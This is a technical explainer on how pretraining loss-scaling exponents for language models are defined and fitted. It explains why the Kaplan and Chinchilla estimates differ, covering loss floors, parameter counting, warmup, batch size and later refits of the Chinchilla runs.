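# The stability of pretraining loss-scaling exponents across data, architectures and laboratories

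## What is a loss-scaling exponent, and which one is meant?

A loss-scaling exponent describes how quickly a language model's prediction error falls as the computation used to train it increases, with a larger exponent meaning a faster fall. The two main studies appear to disagree by a factor of about three. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports an exponent on compute of 0.050, while the formula fitted to the training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) implies about 0.154. Most of the gap arises because the two numbers describe different quantities, so both can be correct for the same loss curve.

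A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are mostly words or parts of words, and the tokenizer is the rule that cuts text into them. Pretraining is the long first stage of making a model. Developers feed the model large amounts of text, and after each batch an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

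Pretraining loss (L) is the average cross-entropy of these predictions on text held out from training. For a single token, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A loss of 2.5 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 8 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 13.5 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss in place of held-out loss, which is reasonable as long as a run does not exhaust its corpus.

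The scale of a run is measured by its number of parameters (N), training tokens (D) or floating-point operations, called compute (C). These are related by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. Each token takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and about four more on the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a full count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling papers (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), points out that the approximation is less accurate for models that process very long texts at once. Researchers also define N differently. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues included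 them.

### The power law and the Chinchilla form

A quantity y follows a power law in x when y = k·x^(−p), where p is the exponent and k is the coefficient. Every doubling of x then multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(−p). On logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope −p, and k sets its height. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute. Their exponent for parameter count is 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, since the exponent for compute is 0.050.

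In those laws the whole loss shrinks toward zero, although Kaplan and colleagues conceded that performance must flatten out before that. Text is not fully predictable, and no model, however large, can know which word a writer will pick. Hoffmann and colleagues built this limit into their formula, which now usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

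E is the irreducible loss, the value the loss approaches as N and D grow without limit. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. A/N^α is the part due to the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the part due to finite training. The size exponent α and the data exponent β determine how fast each part shrinks, and A and B are coefficients. From more than 400 trained models, Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Theory for simpler cases had led them to expect both exponents to be nearer one half. They urged later work to raise the two values, so they evidently did not think of them as fixed.

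### From two exponents to one

A developer with a given budget cannot choose N and D independently. The compute-optimal frontier is the lowest loss reachable at each budget when the developer splits it best, and under C = 6ND it follows from the Chinchilla form in a few lines. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A bigger model shrinks the first of the two variable terms. It also leaves fewer tokens to train on, and so swells the other. The best N lies where the derivative is zero, and multiplying that condition through by N gives

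αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, then, the size term and the data term stand in the ratio β to α, whatever the budget. Solving for N yields

N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best model size therefore grows as C^a, with the allocation exponent a = β/(α+β), and the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). These go back into the loss. The size term falls as C to the power −αa, and the data term as C to the power −β(1−a). Both products equal αβ/(α+β), so the two terms shrink in step and the frontier is itself a power law above a floor:

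L = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

This γ is the compute exponent. For α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, γ is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154, and a is about 0.45. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) goes through the same derivation with the less rounded values 0.3392 and 0.2849 and gets 0.155 and 0.46. The formula for γ can also be written as 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, which makes γ smaller than both α and β. It is smaller because any increase in compute has to be split between parameters and tokens.

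An exponent of 0.154 means that every doubling of compute removes about 10 percent of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute. Pearce and Song also report γ = 0.178, which follows from a later refit of the Chinchilla runs by the research group Epoch AI. With that value, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, so a difference of 0.024 in the exponent almost halves the compute needed.

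Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. With the less rounded constants, the formula predicts that the best model for that amount of compute would have roughly 40 billion parameters, train on 2.4 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 1.917. It predicts a loss of 1.920 for Chinchilla. Because the loss changes very little near the optimum, experimenters looking for its lowest point have to compare nearly equal losses, which makes the exponent a hard to estimate.

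The allocation exponent a also does not determine how fast the loss falls, because it depends only on the ratio of β to α. If α and β are both 0.2, a is 0.5 and γ is 0.1; if both are 0.5, a is still 0.5 but γ is 0.25. So studies that agree that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion agree on a, but their values of γ can still differ.

The advice to train on 20 tokens per parameter concerns this allocation. The best ratio is constant only if a is exactly one half. Under the parametric fit of Hoffmann and colleagues, it rises from 27 tokens per parameter for a model of one billion parameters to 94 for a model of one trillion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule of 20 only minimises training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more tokens, which places it off the frontier.

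### How one curve gives both 0.05 and 0.15

Suppose now that a researcher ignores the floor and fits the total loss as a power of compute, L = k·C^(−f). The result, f, is the total-loss exponent, and the 0.050 of Kaplan and colleagues is a number of this sort. If the true curve has the form E + K·C^(−γ), its slope on logarithmic axes is easy to find. The derivative of L with respect to ln C is −γ·K·C^(−γ), which is −γ(L − E), and dividing by L turns it into a proportional rate:

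local f = γ(L − E)/L

The total-loss exponent is the compute exponent times the fraction of the loss that is still reducible. With γ = 0.154 and E = 1.69 it takes these values along the frontier:

| Total loss L | Reducible loss L − E | Local slope f |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.31 | 0.067 |
| 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.050 |
| 2.2 | 0.51 | 0.036 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.009 |

At a loss of 2.5 the curve has a slope of 0.050 and an underlying exponent of 0.154, so fitting the same data without the floor gives an exponent about a third as large as fitting it with the floor. Pearce and Song showed this by simulation. They generated synthetic losses from the Chinchilla formula, restricted them to model sizes like those of Kaplan and colleagues, counted compute without embeddings, and fitted a power law with no floor. The fitted exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that they quote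 for the Kaplan study and well below the 0.155 to 0.178 of the formula that generated the data.

In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) collected exponents from the literature and likewise found that nearly all studies that fit without a floor report about 0.05. Fitting Hoffmann and colleagues' data without a floor also gives about 0.05.

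If there is a floor above zero and γ is constant, the formula implies that f must fall toward zero as the loss nears E. A fit without a floor can still match its data very well, because the curve bends so gently that it looks straight over that range, but it can mislead beyond it. Going from a loss of 2.5 to 2.0 takes about 87 times as much compute if f stays at 0.05, but about 510 times as much on the curve in the table. All of this depends on the value of E, which nobody observes directly.

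Terms and notation also differ between papers. Hoffmann and colleagues, and Pearce and Song, often call the exponents "coefficients". Ferbach and colleagues write D for parameters and N for tokens, the reverse of the usual choice, and use f for the exponent whether or not their fit includes a floor. Anyone comparing exponents across papers has to check which equation each one came from.

### Changing the coefficient and changing the exponent

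Suppose a laboratory finds a better architecture or optimizer. The standard way to express the gain is the compute multiplier: how many times more compute the old method needs to match the loss of the new one. If both methods share the same E and the same γ, and only K differs, equal loss requires

C_old/C_new = (K_old/K_new)^(1/γ)

Compute does not appear on the right-hand side, so the multiplier is the same at every scale, and the new curve is the old one shifted along a logarithmic compute axis. Because γ is small, a modest change in K has a much larger effect on the multiplier. For example, lowering K by 5 percent gives a multiplier of 1.4.

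The advantage from an improved exponent grows with compute, unlike the advantage from an improved constant. Suppose two methods reach the same loss at some budget, with γ = 0.154 for the old and 0.170 for the new. When the new method is given a thousand times that budget, the old one needs 2.0 times as much compute as the new one to match its loss. At a million times the budget, it needs 4.2 times as much. Claiming to have improved the exponent is therefore much bolder than claiming to have improved the constant.

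A better exponent is also harder to establish. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that one training method's multiplier over its baseline rises from 1.09 to 1.16 with scale, and interprets this as a better exponent. That inference follows if the two methods have the same loss floor, E. A rise that small could also come from slightly different values of E, or from the interpolation between neighbouring runs needed to estimate the multiplier.

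Coefficients are also more arbitrary than exponents. Counting compute in petaflop-days instead of single operations changes K but not γ. Measuring loss in bits instead of nats rescales both K and E, and also leaves γ unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that the constants in their laws depend on vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning, but they did not say this about the exponents.

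The idea that progress changes the coefficient but not the exponent is older than transformers. Li and colleagues trace power laws in dataset size back to a 2001 study of a language task by Banko and Brill. Hestness, Narang and colleagues ran the first broad test in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using roughly 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained on increasingly large slices of each dataset, picked the best model size for each slice, and plotted error against data. For models that predict whole words, two considerably different recurrent architectures had the same data exponent, 0.0656, to within one percent. For models that predict characters, the exponent was 0.0936 with one optimizer and 0.0954 with another, and the better optimizer lowered the curve by about 5 percent. Hestness and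 colleagues concluded that improvements shift the curve without steepening it, and reported finding nothing that affected the exponent. Their own figures suggest a qualification, since the exponent differed between word and character models. All of these are floorless exponents on total loss, from models and datasets that are tiny by present standards. Two years later, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) treated error as a joint function of model size and data size, a step that leads naturally to the two-variable formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann.

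### What it would mean for an exponent to be stable

In the strongest sense, an exponent is stable if it keeps its value when the data, tokenizer, architecture, optimizer or laboratory changes. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, defend a version of this. They argue that general features of how language models learn fix α and β at 1/3 each, which makes γ = 1/6 and *a* = 1/2, and that data and architecture affect the coefficients. They contrast this with what they call the mainstream view, that the exponents derive from power laws in the data and change when the data change. As evidence, they fix the exponents at their theoretical values, fit only the coefficients, and obtain good fits to three families of models. This makes the hypothesis plausible but does less to exclude nearby values, because 0.167 and 0.154 are hard to tell apart over a limited range.

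Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured a size exponent of about 0.12 under plain gradient descent and about 0.31 under a more sophisticated optimizer. They used random-feature regression, a simplified model that theorists favour, and left open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

An exponent might also be the same across data, architectures and laboratories and still change with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a hint of this when they fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their frontier and got different lines. They left the curvature for later work. A curve with different exponents in different ranges of scale is a broken power law. Ferbach and colleagues fit one by adding a second power term to the floor, and in their runs the exponent is about 0.21 at small budgets and about 0.03 at large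 ones. If that description is right, a single fitted γ is an average over the range of scales tested, and it will drift as budgets grow.

Finally, an exponent can change when only the analysis changes. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways from overlapping sets of runs and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which suggests that a is fairly stable. The compute exponent was less stable, rising from 0.155 to 0.178 in the refit. Readers often cannot check how a published value was obtained, because only 36 of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey define the variables in their equations and only 28 describe how they fitted the curve.

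## Why did the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies disagree?

The missing loss floor explains most of the gap between the two compute exponents, but it does not explain a second disagreement, over the allocation exponent *a*. Kaplan and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.73, which means that with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.4 times larger and train on 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.50, so both should grow 3.2-fold. Developers followed Kaplan's 2020 advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher (DeepMind's predecessor to Chinchilla) had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

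In 2024, two groups traced the disagreement mainly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and trained small models. Both causes also affect the compute exponent, since the loss at each compute budget depends on how well the models at that budget were trained.

### The two experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on WebText2, a corpus of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Nearly every run lasted 250,000 updates on batches of 524,288 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or more than five passes through the corpus. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rose from zero over the first 3,000 updates (the warmup) and then fell back to zero along a cosine curve. To find the best model for a small compute budget, they compared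 the models' learning curves at the point where each had used up that budget, so their data for short runs came from the early part of long runs.

Kaplan et al. estimated the allocation exponent in two ways. Reading the best model size directly off the learning curves gave 0.73. A formula for loss in terms of model size and number of updates, fitted to the same curves, predicted 0.71. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but both estimates come from the same runs, so any fault in the training recipe would affect both.

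Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of MassiveText, a mixture of web pages, books, news, computer code and Wikipedia. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, so that the rate had fallen tenfold by the end. They then estimated how the best model size grows with compute in three ways. The first method trained each model size at four lengths, spanning a factor of 16, and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to locate the minimum loss. The third fitted the Chinchilla form to the final losses. All three gave exponents well below Kaplan's 0.73, and the widest uncertainty range from resampling the data, that of the second method, was 0.46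 to 0.53.

The Chinchilla team tested the two scaling laws against each other. For a budget of 10^21 operations, the Kaplan law gave an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters and their own law gave about 2.9 billion. They trained one model of each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The better-known comparison is between Chinchilla and Gopher, which used about the same compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and predicted every part of a varied test collection better. This comparison is less clean because Chinchilla also had an improved optimizer and higher-precision arithmetic, which alone lowered the loss in a separate test on a model of 680 million parameters.

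### Why Kaplan's exponents come in pairs

Papers cite Kaplan's allocation exponent as either 0.88 or 0.73, and the exponent on compute as either 0.057 or 0.050. The larger number in each pair is the raw measurement, and the smaller one includes a correction for batch size.

The optimizer averages over a batch of tokens before each update. Up to a certain critical size, a larger batch reduces the number of updates needed without wasting much compute. Beyond it, the extra tokens bring little. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size depends on the loss, roughly as

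B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76 tokens

A small model with a high loss therefore has a small critical batch, and the fixed batch of 524,288 tokens was far too large for it. They estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a suitably small batch:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

At a loss of 6, the critical batch is about 40,000 tokens and the correction divides the compute by 14. At a loss of 3, the critical batch is about 1.1 million tokens and the correction divides the compute by only 1.5. The correction therefore widens the compute gap between low-compute and high-compute runs. With the raw exponent of 0.057, the loss falls from 6 to 3 over 5.3 orders of magnitude in compute. After the correction, the same fall takes about 6.3. All logarithmic slopes against compute shrink in that proportion, so 0.057 becomes 0.048 and 0.88 becomes 0.74, close to the published 0.050 and 0.73.

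Kaplan and colleagues recommended using the corrected values for prediction. But they had not rerun the small models with smaller batches, and they had little confidence in the rule for losses far outside the range they had measured.

### The first suspect: the learning-rate schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. A model that had seen one billion tokens in the Kaplan study was at the start of a schedule planned for 131 billion, so its learning rate was still high and its loss was worse than if the run had been planned for one billion. This made short runs look less effective than they are, which Hoffmann and colleagues argued had pushed up the estimate of *a*. In their own tests, loss was clearly worse when the decay was planned for a run more than 25 percent longer than the actual one. They also pointed to model size. Most of their models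 had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the Kaplan study had fewer than 100 million, and they observed a slight curvature in the frontier as models grew.

Their test shows that a mismatched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the allocation exponent. To change the exponent, the increase in loss would have to vary with scale in the right way. Both 2024 studies checked this, and neither found learning-rate decay to be the main cause of the disagreement.

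### What counts as a parameter

Pearce and Song worked almost entirely from published numbers. They calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured if the Chinchilla formula were exactly right. By changing only the definition of the parameter count N and the range of model sizes, they reproduced most of the difference between the Chinchilla exponent and Kaplan's 0.73.

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of N because the loss then followed a cleaner trend across models of different depth. They left them out of the compute as well. In a large model this hardly matters. In a small one the embeddings can be most of the model, since every token in the vocabulary needs its own vector. If a model keeps a fixed ratio of width to depth, its width grows as the cube root of its non-embedding parameters, and the embeddings grow in proportion to the width. Pearce and Song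 therefore wrote

N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

and fitted ω ≈ 47,500 to the list of Chinchilla models. A model with one million non-embedding parameters then has another 4.7 million in its embeddings. The two shares are equal at about ten million, and at one billion the embeddings are under 5 percent of the total.

Putting this into the Chinchilla form changes the size term to A/(N + ω·N^(1/3))^α. For very small models the cube-root part dominates, so the term shrinks only as N^(−α/3). Adding counted parameters to such a model barely changes its true size, and the counted size has to grow quickly to keep the size term in step with the data term. The allocation exponent is then

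*a* = β/(α/3 + β)

instead of β/(α + β). With the constants from Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, that is 0.76 for the smallest models and 0.51 for the largest. In between it is higher still. At ten million non-embedding parameters their formula gives a local value of about 0.85.

Under this way of counting, the true relation is therefore a curve, and the exponent from a straight-line fit depends on which part of the curve is fitted. Pearce and Song simulated learning curves for 20 models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, the same range as the Kaplan study, and fitted a line to the frontier. They got an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. However, the simulation applies the Chinchilla formula far outside its range, and more than two thirds of the simulated models are smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

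A small experiment supports the argument where the simulation is weakest. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters on BookCorpus. The runs gave *a* = 0.49 when analysed by total parameters and compute, and 0.74 when embeddings were excluded. With the learning rate tuned for each model, *a* was 0.49 without decay, 0.46 with a single decay schedule like that of Kaplan and colleagues, and 0.49 with a separate schedule for each of six run lengths, like those of Hoffmann and colleagues. The difference between the two groups' schedules was small and in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed. Using one untuned learning rate for all models gave 0.58, which suggests that tuning matters. The models used only 16 tokens of context, so they are far from practical systems.

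The same reasoning applies to the compute exponent. Pearce and Song's simulation gave 0.066 to 0.069 when fitted without a floor. When they counted compute in Kaplan's way and at Kaplan's scale, a power law without a floor fit the simulated losses better than one with a floor. They suggest this may be why Kaplan and colleagues chose the simpler form. However, they compare their allocation exponent with Kaplan's corrected value of 0.73, but their loss exponent with the raw value of 0.057. The simulated loss exponent is 32% to 38% higher than the corrected value of 0.050.

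### Removing the causes one at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, retrained the models instead. They completed more than 900 runs across 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters, each using up to 2.6 × 10^19 operations. They trained on OpenWebText2, a set of pages linked from Reddit that resembles Kaplan's data, and on RefinedWeb, a filtered web crawl that resembles the largest part of the Chinchilla mixture. They first copied Kaplan's batch size, warmup, decay plan and way of counting, which gave an exponent close to the raw 0.88, and then made corrections one at a time. They also extrapolated each RefinedWeb fit to the compute used to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

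| Recipe, each row adding to the one above | *a*, OpenWebText2 | *a*, RefinedWeb | Best model at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.864 | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Warmup scaled to model size | 0.603 | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Decay planned for each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned by model size, decay removed | 0.518 | 0.497 | 77 billion |

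The first correction by Porian and colleagues refines the one Pearce and Song had made. A transformer has an input table that turns each token into a vector and an output layer that turns the final vector into a score for every possible token. Looking up a row of the input table takes almost no computation, but the output layer requires a full matrix multiplication for every token. Porian and colleagues therefore counted the output layer's parameters and left out the input table's. The output layer holds 94 percent of the counted parameters in their smallest model and 8 percent in their largest.

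Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, that is about as many tokens as the best run uses in total, or more. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was otherwise useful to get past the warmup. The best number of tokens then grew slowly with compute, so nearly all additional compute went into model size and the exponent *a* came out high. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters.

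Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length, as Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation suggests, changed the exponent by only 0.03. Under the Kaplan schedule, the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5 percent at these budgets anyway. Hoffmann and colleagues were right that the schedule distorted the result, but most of the distortion came from the start of the schedule rather than the end.

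The last correction is to the optimizer settings. With batches of 524,288 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues used 642 short runs of six of their smaller models to find good settings, and extended the trends to the other sizes. The best batch size grew roughly as N^(2/3) and the best learning rate fell roughly as N^(−1/3). With small batches, the optimizer also had to average its estimates of gradient size over more updates. With these settings and a constant learning rate, *a* was one half.

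The order of the stepwise corrections seems to matter little here. Porian and colleagues ran the tuned optimizer settings with Kaplan's warmup and counting method and got an exponent of 0.717. Tuning thus lowers the exponent by 0.12 when it comes first and by 0.105 when it comes after the corrections for counting and warmup. The 0.717 result also settles the question of the paired exponents. Kaplan's batch-size formula had predicted that suitable batches would lower the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, and real runs with suitable batches gave almost exactly that value.

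Counting is the largest cause in these experiments, but it accounts for somewhat less than half of the gap between the raw exponent and 0.5. Pearce and Song could attribute nearly all of the gap to counting because they started from 0.73, where the batch-size correction had already removed part of the error, and because they simulated much smaller models. They did not examine warmup. If warmup contributed as much to Kaplan's result as it does in the table, counting alone should have produced an exponent below 0.73, but their simulation produced one slightly above it.

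All these errors fade with scale. The output layer becomes a small share of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small share of training, and large models train well with a wider range of optimizer settings. But an error at the small end of a logarithmic plot still changes the slope of the whole fitted line, and readers of Kaplan and colleagues extended that line to models a hundred times larger. The main weakness of Porian and colleagues' work is also small scale. Their largest compute budget in the table is more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. They also chose the optimizer settings from runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could bias their result toward Chinchilla's, but they estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio would change the exponent by less than 0.032.

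Kaplan's settings gave a fairly accurate curve of loss against compute, even though they led to a poor allocation of compute between model size and training data. Poor warmup and oversized batches raised the loss of the small models by up to 0.5 nats each, while leaving the output layer out of the count understated the compute those models used. These errors nearly cancelled, so Kaplan's curve lies almost on top of the fully corrected one.

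Decay, by contrast, hardly affected *a*, but it lowered the loss by an amount that grew with compute, and so appeared to make the loss fall faster. A setting that changes the slope of the loss curve changes the compute exponent γ, even if the best split stays the same. Porian and colleagues did not pursue this effect.

### What a poor allocation does to the compute exponent

The formula γ = αβ/(α+β) holds only if the developer splits every budget in the best way. Suppose that the Chinchilla formula is correct, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and that a laboratory follows Kaplan's rule, so that N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. The size term then falls as

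C^(−0.73 × 0.34) = C^(−0.248)

and the data term as

C^(−0.27 × 0.28) = C^(−0.076)

On the optimal path, the size and data terms of the loss both fall as C^(−0.154). The laboratory reduces the size term faster than this and the data term at half this rate. The data term therefore eventually makes up nearly all of the reducible loss, and the measured exponent drifts toward 0.076.

The drift takes a while to appear. Let the laboratory start from a budget at which its split happens to be ideal:

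| Growth in compute | Reducible loss left, best split | Reducible loss left, Kaplan's split | Local exponent, Kaplan's split | Compute overspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 100% | 0.154 | 1× |
| 1,000× | 35% | 41% | 0.110 | 2.8× |
| 1,000,000× | 12% | 21% | 0.088 | 36× |

At the starting point the exponent is exactly γ, because a small error in the split around the optimum doesn't change the loss to first order. A study covering a factor of 1,000 in compute would find an average exponent of 0.130. Its loss curve would look normal, and the study might report 0.130 as a property of language models.

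The extreme case is a fixed number of tokens, which is roughly what developers used between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. If D stays at 300 billion, the data term does not fall as the model grows. With the less rounded Chinchilla constants, the formula then predicts a loss of 1.91 for an infinitely large model, about the same as for Chinchilla with its 70 billion parameters. It predicts 1.97 for Gopher.

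Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem in their own laws. Under their allocation, the number of tokens grows only as about C^0.26, and they had measured that data-limited loss falls as D^(−0.095). Loss could then fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but their compute law predicted C^(−0.050). They calculated that the two curves would cross near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. They concluded that their laws must break down by that point, and conjectured that the loss there, about 1.7 nats, might be close to the inherent unpredictability of text. Chinchilla's compute budget two years later was about two thirds of the amount at the crossing. If Kaplan and colleagues had let tokens grow as C^0.5, the data law would have allowed loss to fall as C^(−0.048), nearly removing the contradiction.

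A measured compute exponent depends on the training recipe as well as the model family and corpus. The recipe includes the rule for splitting compute between model size and training tokens, the warmup, the batch size, and the method of counting parameters and compute. An error in any of these changes the measured exponent if the error's effect varies with scale.

### The part that neither study isolates

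The two original studies also used different text and tokenizers. Pearce and Song list both among the differences they did not model, along with details of the architecture, and judge them minor because the remaining gap is small. Porian and colleagues ran every step on two corpora, and the results differ by at most 0.03 at any step and by 0.02 at the end. This is only a partial test, because both corpora are stand-ins for the originals and the models used the same tokenizer on both. DeepSeek had obtained a higher allocation exponent, 0.578, on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the data. Porian and colleagues suspect instead that the corpus was too small for DeepSeek's runs, so the models trained on the same text more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues also found *a* near one half when they checked two other datasets.

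All of this evidence concerns the allocation exponent, which would stay the same if different data changed α and β in proportion. The compute exponent would change, and the two studies still disagree on it. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the losses from their tuned runs and obtained a compute exponent of about 0.1. This fit predicted the loss of a larger run well, but the fits to their less carefully tuned recipes did not. The Chinchilla data give a much higher exponent, 0.155 to 0.178, even though the two studies agree on how to split compute between model size and training tokens. The gap could come from the data, from the much smaller compute budgets Porian and colleagues used, or from the difficulty of estimating a floor from runs whose losses stay far above it.

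## How much of a reported exponent comes from the fitting?

Analyses of the Chinchilla runs alone have produced compute exponents from 0.155 to 0.196, although they all used the same formula and largely the same losses. Researchers working with other sets of runs have changed the exponent after training was finished, by a third or more when they allowed a different loss floor or used a different formula, and by about 14 percent when they counted compute differently.

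### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues fits the five constants of the Chinchilla form (E, A, B, α and β) to the final losses of their runs. A curve-fitting algorithm starts from a guess and adjusts the constants so that the predicted losses better match the measured ones. It stops when another adjustment would barely improve the match. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

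"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" recovered data for 245 of the more than 400 Chinchilla runs from a figure that plots each run as a dot by model size and compute, with colour showing loss. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. The paper excluded five models that had seen fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other runs with similar compute.

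The published formula fitted these runs badly, mostly because its constants were rounded. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens this rounding alone raises the data term by 13 percent. Using the unrounded constants removed most of the mismatch. The rest arose because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the mismatch over all runs instead of adding it up. This made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the curve-fitting algorithm stopped before it reached the best values. A lead author of the Chinchilla paper confirmed this.

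The same fault also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula a hundred times, each time to a random 80 percent of the data, and measuring how much the answers varied. Because the algorithm barely moved from its starting point, the answers barely varied, and the reported range for the allocation exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got a range about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range as narrow as Hoffmann's would have needed about 2,500 times as many runs, or some 600,000.

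Letting the fitting algorithm finish hardly changed α, but it raised β from 0.285 to 0.366 and the loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82. The higher β accounts for most of the rise in the compute exponent γ from 0.155 to 0.178. α and β each have a standard error of 0.02, which gives γ a standard error of about 0.007 if the errors are independent and 0.010 if they are perfectly correlated. The allocation exponent rose to 0.51, in line with the other two Chinchilla methods, and the best number of tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget fell from about 70 to about 20.

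That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the other methods, which fits a parabola at each compute budget, also has problems. A parabola is symmetric, but under the Chinchilla form the loss rises at different rates on the two sides of the optimum unless α equals β. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in such fits and attributes the resulting extrapolation errors to poor choices of which models to train.

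The replication also got the model sizes wrong by about 10 percent. The figure's model-size axis has no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues estimated positions on it from the height of the text labels. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* found the error by reading the coordinates directly from the PDF. Refitting with the corrected sizes changed the exponents by no more than their standard errors.

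The table gives the four fits in order of their floors, with γ calculated from α and β.

| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | E | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Shape of Code, corrected model sizes | 1.80 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.174 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.196 |

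Restoring the five unusual runs raises γ by 0.018, nearly as much as correcting the algorithm did. In every row a higher floor goes with a higher γ, while α stays almost the same.

Within the range of compute that the Chinchilla team tested, the original and repaired formulas are hard to tell apart. On the compute-optimal frontier they predict losses of 2.921 and 2.927 at 10^19 operations, and 2.295 and 2.306 at 10^21. At Chinchilla's own budget they predict 1.92 and 1.97. The repaired formula predicts the higher loss there despite its larger exponent, because its floor is higher. So a larger γ doesn't by itself mean that a laboratory can expect lower losses from more compute. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that several studies, including some of Epoch AI's own, had already used the faulty constants.

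Very different sets of constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the choice of curve-fitting algorithm then determines which set a paper reports. For example, when Li and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data starting from the published constants, the algorithm returned nearly the same constants, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit.

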